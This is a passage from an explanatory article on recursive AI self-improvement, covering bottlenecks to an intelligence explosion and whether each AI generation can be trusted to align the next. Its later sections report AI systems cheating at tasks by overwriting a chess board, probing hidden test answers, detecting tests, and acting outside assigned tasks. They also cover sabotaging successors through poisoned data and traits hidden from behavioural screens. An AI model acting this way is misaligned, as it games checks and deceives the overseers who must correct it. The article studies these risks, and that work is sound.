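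In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much model improvements speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is therefore weak evidence that the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself, and we can infer little from it about how close the loop was to doing so.

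Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that progress kept accelerating, because Amdahl's law applies to training as well. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can never cut the total computing power by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think growth spurts are likely because they expect AI to help most with the parts of training where results are easy to check.

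Their model also gives a precise form to the dispute over whether an AI system that is good at AI research could develop every other ability. The condition for acceleration includes only the abilities that help with AI research, so an AI system's skill at improving algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in most other work.

### Loops through chips and money

The calculations so far hold hardware fixed, but companies don't intend to keep theirs fixed. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed what happens when several feedback loops reinforce each other in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Better AI could help design better chips. It also earns money that buys more chips and data, which help produce better AI.

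In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the loops' strengths add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, extra training compute and data paid for by the AI's earnings add 0.3, and extra computing power for research adds 0.2. None of these would make progress accelerate on its own, but together they total 1.1. An $r$ below 1 on fixed hardware therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though it makes a very sudden one less likely, because factories and data centres take years to build.

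Hardware research has also had high returns. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for GPUs, though they think these figures may be too high. Chan and colleagues say the analysis by Davidson and his co-authors shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks resisted automation. They add that nobody has data on which tasks would resist it or how much those tasks would slow progress.

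The loop through money already exists on a small scale, since a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. To estimate how strong this loop is, Cunningham and colleagues would need five more quantities. One of them is how much a gain in capability adds to output or revenue, on which there is little direct evidence.

### Why progress can't become infinitely fast

In the standard model, a company can reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers. Even if $\lambda$ is only 0.5, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current level of the software limits how much extra researchers can contribute.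 Beyond a certain number, more researchers add almost nothing until the software improves. However, this model is harder to fit to data.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies another obstacle: the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI system has to produce an improvement, and somebody or something has to build it into the next system, before it can help with further research. If each round takes at least a week, there are at most about 52 rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total gain is finite, however large.

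Infinite growth in a finite time would require the rounds of improvement to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into one year, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would take infinitely long in total. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could get arbitrarily short. Some are already short, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but he expects the gains from those to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

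Progress could still be extremely fast. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite. Ord considers it plausible that progress would start at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a steady but much higher rate, then level off as the software nears its limits. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into every year and bring many of the same dangers.

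### What the theorists disagree about

Cunningham and colleagues want to track the strength of the loop and predict when it will cross 1, which they call arguably the most important measurement for judging whether acceleration will become self-sustaining. Ord doubts that people can learn as much from this measurement as they hope. Whether growth would run to infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. He accepts a strength above 1 as some evidence, but also wants companies to report their generation times. The two positions are fairly close in practice, because Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that an acceleration may not last.

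The disagreement about fixed hardware matters more. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper-count estimates that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill, who produced those estimates, get values below 1 once they hold compute fixed. The two groups agree on the data but treat compute differently. The field is also small. Eth, Davidson and Korinek co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu all worked on the one by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among several of these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

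Better data would help more than another model. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They would also like companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. They found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running agents.

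## What slows the loop: computing power, time, data and checking

Suppose a company automates its research and gets a hundred times as much research labour, but its chips stay the same. How much faster its research goes depends on how well the extra labour can substitute for more computing power.

### Computing power

Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula, in which a single number sets how easily one input replaces the other:

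$$F = \left(aL^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $F$ is the total research effort, $L$ is labour (human or AI), $K$ is experiment compute and $a$ is the weight of labour. The number $\rho$ is 1 if labour and compute are interchangeable and falls as they become harder to swap. Let $L$ and $K$ both start at 1, with $a = 0.5$, and raise $L$ to 100. If the two are poor substitutes, with $\rho = -1$, then

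$$F = (0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5)^{-1} \approx 2$$

If they are good substitutes, with $\rho = 0.5$, then

$$F = (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5)^{2} \approx 30$$

The table adds some values in between, and a second case with 100,000 times the labour.

| $\rho$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
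| 0 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

When $\rho$ is negative, research cannot exceed the ceiling, however much labour is added. The row for $\rho = 0$ uses the square-root rule that Cotra used to estimate uplift at Anthropic.

Estimates for other parts of the economy mostly run from −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is equivalent to −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make it less than six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these estimates are a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than of having better ones.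 In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one as it would be if they were all average.

Forethought finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because excellent researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. Its best guess is that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0. The exact value within that range makes little difference with 100 times the labour but a large difference with 100,000 times, so on this view computing power would limit the later stages of an explosion more than its beginning. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. It describes all of this as a rough research note.

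The agents also need chips to run on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share presumably started very small, but a company that keeps adding agents will eventually take chips away from the agents' experiments.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

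Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the trade-off using figures on pay, headcount, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay. The two inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other.

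The first version of the model uses raw computing power and gives $\sigma = 2.58$. The companies bought more of the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace the other. With this value, a hundred times the labour in the example above would raise research effort about 35-fold.

The second version assumes that researchers need *near-frontier experiments*, whose size keeps pace with the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the same spending pattern means that the companies were spending more on the input whose price was rising, presumably because they couldn't do without it. This version gives $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers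 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If $\sigma$ is above 1, a software-only explosion requires returns to research effort, $r$, above 1, as in the simpler growth models. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to get *easier* to find as the software advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

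Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of research and development compute went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the results, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both. The assumption is worst for the second version because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what that version is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit isn't reassuring. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. With a different method, $\sigma$ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of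 1, though the implied ceiling is so high (over 300 times in the example) that it would hardly matter early on.

Better data might narrow these ranges, but the two versions differ over whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier training run. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, each 1% of the size of its frontier run. If the next frontier run is ten times larger and a useful experiment must still be 1% of it, the same chips can run only ten a month. Better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiment and the frontier run more efficient in the same proportion. If the experiments can stay small, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also treats this question as a crux of the debate about a software explosion.

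Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones. Forethought argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen sharply, but progress hasn't slowed.

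This is a good argument against the strictest form of the limit. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because training runs kept growing throughout the period and some algorithms show their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs, so a test on a small model would have underestimated it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, past software progress depended partly on growing compute.

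Extrapolating well from small runs also isn't enough unless researchers keep getting better at it. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier run, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but they get that gain only once. When the frontier run grows again, they have to learn from a smaller fraction of it to keep doing as many experiments. Automated researchers might well improve at this, but nobody has measured whether they do.

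### Time

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them. If every new generation needed a fresh run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year.

The runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It can't keep growing, for a reason that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had explained: a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Consider a run that lasts $D$ years and has to finish on a given date. A longer run does more computing, but it has to start earlier, with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate $g$, the value of the run is proportional to

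$$D\,e^{-gD}$$

which is largest when $D = 1/g$. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes $g$ about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. It expected frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, give or take a couple of years.

By the same formula, if an intelligence explosion made software progress ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would drop to about a month, because companies would gain much more by waiting for better algorithms. But a one-month run gets about an eighth of the computing that an 8.6-month run gets on the same chips, and the new algorithms would have to make up the difference.

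The more immediate workaround is to pretrain one model and then improve it repeatedly through post-training. Chan and colleagues mention this route, and also the possibility that more efficient training will reach a given ability sooner, but they say it is unclear how far either can go. In Ord's analysis, the lower limit on the length of a round rules out infinitely fast growth. That limit therefore depends on how much further a company can improve a model it has already pretrained.

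### Data

Models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is growing too slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data won't support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they will struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any human can.

In mathematics and coding, an automatic checker can usually mark a model's attempts within seconds or minutes, and the correct ones become training data. In biology, a model can easily propose a thousand molecules, but somebody has to make them and test them on cells or animals. If each round of experiments takes two weeks, only 26 rounds can be run one after another in a year, however many AI agents are available to analyze the results. The results are also noisy, so the model may learn from a fluke.

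AI research is closer to coding than to medicine. Agents can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped, and they can produce practice tasks in bulk. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop AI systems from improving at AI research than at medicine.

Epoch AI thinks better data could account for most of the gains in software efficiency that people call algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering pretraining text, which probably gives a boost only once, and producing post-training tasks, which companies can expand and partly automate. Growth models that extrapolate past gains will be too optimistic if those gains came mainly from better filtering. Gains from better post-training tasks could continue for longer, as long as somebody can check the answers.

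### Checking

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much computation checking takes when agents improve their own harness, notes or skills while the model's weights stay fixed. They gave agents running on two models a stream of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, and recorded each result before the agent could learn from it. They counted all the tokens the agents used, both on the tasks and on trying to improve, and called the tokens used on trying to improve the RSI tax, after recursive self-improvement.

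Three of the methods test each proposed change by running the agent again on tasks it has already done. One of them is RRSI, the restrained form of self-modification that Huxiu described. The team compared these three methods with an agent that never changes and one that only keeps a note. After every four tasks, the note-keeping agent reviews its recent failures and rewrites the note, which can't exceed 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages. It never tests whether the new note is better. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four combinations of model and task stream, and the token counts are totals.

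| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens used (millions) | Share of the RSI tax spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 54.5% | 932 | No tax |
| Short note | 59.2% | 951 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

Verification took 75% to 94% of the tokens spent on improvement, or roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens used. The note-keeping agent matched or beat the three methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. RRSI nearly tripled token use but was barely more accurate than an agent that had learned nothing.

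The difference in token use is much more reliable than the difference in accuracy. On one of the streams, the note beat Meta-Harness by a single task out of 89, and the team ran only one ordering of the command-line tasks. Some of the token use, though, comes from how the team adapted the methods. The original EvoSkill scores candidates on a fixed set of tasks, but here it had to rescore its old candidates whenever the set changed. In one setting, this rescoring used 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves.

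The streams were also short, which puts any method that uses many tokens at the start at a disadvantage. With the DeepSeek model on the command-line tasks, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the note-keeping agent, but it had used 578 million to improve itself. If the updates had stopped there and the per-task saving had continued, Meta-Harness would have made up for those tokens after about 1,700 tasks. A frontier company's agents do far more tasks than that, so using this many tokens on improvement could be well worthwhile for such a company.

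Harness changes take less compute and time to check than most other improvements. Checking a new training method means training models with it, so compute and time are the main limits on checking there. Automated researchers could reduce the compute and time needed by testing on fewer tasks or, like ELITE, merging promising changes without testing each one, but this risks letting more bad changes through.

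### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert makes a more general case against fast acceleration in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. Lambert accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But an explosion requires each round to bring a larger improvement than the last, without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent that, which would make progress closer to linear than exponential.

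The underlying idea is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the way that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert sees the same thing in model training. An agent can lower a single error rate, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps with one often harms another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Adding agents doesn't help much because, as Salvaggio argued, they are too alike. They are also hard to manage, since many researchers can keep three or four agents busy but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks for them every day. Companies are also short of chips and argue about who gets them, so they are unlikely to let agents spend billions of dollars of computing on their own experiments.

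Allen's evidence for the brake is not very strong. It includes a peak in patents per person in the second half of the nineteenth century. But total inventions can rise even as inventions per person fall, if the number of inventors grows fast enough. Advocates of an intelligence explosion claim that the number of AI researchers will grow that fast, and the growth models already allow for improvements getting harder to find.

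The objection about resources also looks weaker if the research succeeds. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. A company whose agents could speed up this decline would save enough on serving its customers to cover the price of giving the agents more chips. A person would also struggle to think of 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects models to have the same difficulty soon enough, which is plausible as long as they have poor research taste, but it isn't a permanent limit on research.

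Lambert's strongest point is about improving on many goals at once, since nearly all the published successes of self-improvement involve a single score. But a loop can still matter if its gains shrink each round. If each gain makes possible another 80% as large, together they add up to five times the first. METR's later finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't refute the essay, because that may have been a one-time increase.

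### Chips and power

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the harshest row of the first table, research effort can never exceed twice its starting level on fixed chips, but even that ceiling would rise 3.3-fold a year if compute for experiments grew as fast as total capacity. A hard limit on compute would therefore tie progress to growth in the chip supply, which is still fast. The limit would be tighter if experiments had to grow with frontier training runs, whose compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

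AI can help design better chips, though so far the gains are small next to the growth in the world's computing capacity. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's AI-assisted design work improved a combined measure of power use, performance and chip area by up to about 14%. At the current rate, the world adds 14% to its computing capacity in about six weeks. A new design also has no effect until the chips are made and installed, and Chan and colleagues expect most hardware improvements to depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They suggest that AI could eventually speed up manufacturing too, through robotics, but the robots and factories would take time to build.

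Larger build-outs also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time from deciding to build to having the chips running. At the rate OpenAI had been expanding, it would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times push that back to about 2035. The estimate is for a company's total stock of chips. Individual training runs could grow faster than that stock for a while if they used a larger share of it.

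Better AI can do little about some causes of delay. Data centres need electricity, investors' money and the consent of people who live nearby. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

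## Whether each generation can be trusted to build the next

Shortages of chips, time and data limit how fast AI systems could build their successors, but they don't affect whether a successor would do what people want. A system is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend. People now choose how each model is trained, test it and decide whether to release it. In a fully automated loop, each system would shape the aims of the next, and a flaw in one could be passed on to every later system.

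A system might pass on a flaw to its successor by accident. For example, an agent that tends to exaggerate its results might also exaggerate in the training examples it writes. A system with aims of its own might sabotage its successor by passing on flaws deliberately. People might also lose the knowledge they need to notice either problem. Better screening of training data could stop a lot of accidental inheritance, but a saboteur would look for whatever the screening misses, and screening won't keep working for long if nobody understands what to screen for.

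Anthropic counts alignment among the things it is least certain about in a future of full recursive self-improvement. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Or the models could be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people haven't found, or wise enough to halt development if they find none.

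### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each generation keeps its intended aims with probability 0.99. If nobody repairs the failures, the chance that the aims survive 50 generations is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Now suppose people or other AI systems catch and repair nine in ten failures before the flawed model builds anything. The chance of an unrepaired failure falls to 0.1% per generation, and the aims survive all 50 with a probability of about 95%. In general, if $p$ is the chance that a generation keeps its aims and $c$ is the share of failures caught and repaired, the chance of survival after $n$ generations is

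$$\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^{n}$$

Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly calculates that a 99.9% accurate alignment method drops to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and around 60% after 500, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

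| Assumption | Chance that generation 50 has the intended aims |
|---|---|
| 1% fail per generation, no repairs | 61% |
| 1% fail, nine in ten caught and repaired at once | 95% |
| 1% fail, the share caught falls steadily from 90% to zero | 76% |
| 1% fail, none caught at once, but each later generation has a 10% chance of restoring the aims | 91% |
| 10% fail, no repairs | 0.5% |

The fourth row matters most for the argument that errors must pile up. If later generations can undo a failure, the chance settles at about 91% however long the loop runs. Assuming they can is reasonable for accidental flaws, because each new model gets fresh training and tests, but poor for sabotage, because a system with its own aims would try to prevent the repair. In the third row, models become harder to check as they improve, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

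The formula also treats failures in different generations as independent. They may instead have a common cause, such as an alignment method that works on weak models but stops working above some level of ability. In that case, a long run of good generations would be weak evidence that the next one will be good.

Fifty generations would take more than twelve years if each needed a three-month training run, and people would have time to improve their methods along the way. At a week per generation, they would take less than a year. But a week of changes to a harness probably carries less risk than retraining the model, so the same 1% risk shouldn't apply to both.

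### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best-studied form of accidental inheritance is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded answers in the wrong format, which made up 23% to 38% of the total according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The team then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student showed the teacher's preference, though this additional training had contained only numbers.

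The explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights by some small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on the number task then change by roughly $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In the simplest case, one step of training the student to imitate those outputs shifts the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

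$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so a small step of imitation never pushes the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It doesn't guarantee that the student moves noticeably, and it doesn't hold if the student and teacher started from different weights.

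Experiments mostly suggest that traits do not pass between different kinds of model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trained OLMo and Qwen models on numbers generated by the other family and found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction. But Vo and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, did carry a trait between different kinds of model.

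A company that pretrained a new model for every generation would therefore remove much of this risk. But the obvious way to avoid repeating slow training runs is to pretrain one model and improve it repeatedly, so all the generations would share a base.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data can also transmit traits more complicated than a fondness for owls, which is harmless and can be produced by a one-line instruction. They tuned a teacher model to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

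Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, whose training data contained neither names nor French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Safety tests can easily miss a flaw that appears only under a particular condition.

The team also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have picked up from the internet. The student learned part of this skill from unrelated text. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next word; when it learned from the teacher's ordinary text, it picked up only the format of the answers. The student remained weaker than the teacher in every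 experiment, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that the amount of transfer depends heavily on the set-up.

A model may not even need to write training data to pass on its traits. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student when the teacher only scores words that the student has chosen. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an AI judge's scores can pass on a trait in reinforcement learning, though only for some combinations of trait and student. AI systems already do a lot of grading when other models are trained, so filtering the text they write would not stop traits from passing through their scores.

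### How far the evidence on inheritance goes

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect reliably passes on behaviour. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

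Large-scale training often changes all the weights, so this is a serious limit. It may not apply everywhere, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

The most relevant experiment for a loop of AI systems building AI systems is by Vo and colleagues, who followed a trait for ten generations. They trained a small Qwen model to favour owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, then trained another fresh copy on that model's numbers, and so on, in three separate lines. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals. The next generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. After the initial drop, each generation kept on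 average about 90% of the previous one's rate.

The trait faded rather than compounded, but it faded more slowly inside the model than in its behaviour. The team measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers, and in one of the later layers the tenth generation still had 57.5% of the teacher's shift. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet the shift was still detectable on every question. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the unmodified original model, again without the system prompt, could make it mention owls. At the strongest setting, it did so in an average of 19% of its answers across the three lines, and in 35% in one line. A safety test that looks only at behaviour could therefore pass a model that still carries the trait.

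The experiment was small, with one harmless trait, one model and LoRA training, and two of the three lines were chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. Each generation also restarted from the original model, which presumably helped the trait fade. In a real loop, each model might continue from the previous one's weights, and Vo and colleagues suggest testing whether traits would then grow.

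Good traits could fade in the same way if a company relied on well-behaved models to pass them on, so the company would need to train and test each generation for alignment. Testing the training data isn't enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

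### A system with aims of its own

Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Ordinary failure rates are a poor guide to this danger because a saboteur can choose which flaws to introduce. Suppose a screen catches 90% of harmful datasets, so one made by accident has a 10% chance of passing. A system that can test twenty different harmful datasets against a copy of the screen, each with the same independent chance, will find at least one that passes about 88% of the time.

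Sabotage of this kind would be difficult. The system would need to have lasting aims, hide them, and know how to pass them to its successor. Even people can't yet reliably give an AI system the aims they choose. Subliminal learning might make passing aims on easier, since a successor built on the same base model could pick up some of them without anyone knowing how to describe them. There is little direct evidence either way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted far outside the task they had been given. This shows that agents can disregard the limits people set, but not that they would try to shape a successor.

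Clark adds that training itself may encourage such behaviour. The tasks AI systems practise on are often set up so that cheating is the most efficient solution, which teaches them that cheating is good. Models can also detect when they are being tested, so good scores may not reflect how they behave at other times.

Checking AI agents one at a time may also overstate how aligned they are when they work together. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did, and automated research would probably rely on teams.

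### What people would no longer know

Catching nine in ten failures requires people who can recognise a failure, which they learn to do largely by running experiments and finding out why some go wrong. Chan and colleagues expect that as people become less involved in the research, they will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. When OpenAI's researchers stopped bringing broken experiments to office hours, they presumably got help sooner from agents, but their colleagues saw fewer broken experiments.

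Competition makes this harder to avoid. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A company could still require human approval, but from people who no longer understand the work they approve. Clark worries about a later stage, when AI systems help set the research agenda for their own training and people may lack the instincts to judge whether that agenda is good.

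AI systems can also explain their work, and checking an idea usually takes less time than coming up with it. Whether this is enough depends on how well people can check research they didn't do. The best evidence on that comes from attempts to automate safety research.

### Handing over safety research that has a score

If automated research speeds up work on capabilities, it might speed up work on alignment too. Anthropic tested this in an April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two people recovered 23%. Both worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

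In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion weights to supervise a student model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. If the supervisor scores 60% alone and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

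Two members of the research team spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code on a forum. The researchers had expected several of the agents' successful methods to fail.

The agents worked far longer than the people, 800 hours in all, but being able to run them that long for about $18,000 is part of their appeal. More importantly, people did a lot of the preparation. They chose the problem and the scoring rule, built the datasets, and gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and progressed more slowly.

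The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. They worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to exploit. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked there too, so some of the 97% may come from selecting whatever happened to suit the test.

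To check for this, the team tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method worked on both maths and coding, while the other worked on maths but failed on coding. The team also tried a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap, this time on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, and they didn't test the best method this way.

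An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), came closer to testing whether one generation can align the next. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safety training. The best methods reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to larger models. The agents' methods also beat those proposed by 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

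The team then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most direct evidence that an AI system could align a stronger successor. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise that audit score, so the 65% probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 aligned the model.

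Some of the gains may also have come with weaker instruction-following. The methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten problems, in five cases by about 10 to 12 points. The test was too small to distinguish these drops from chance, so the methods passed the team's check.

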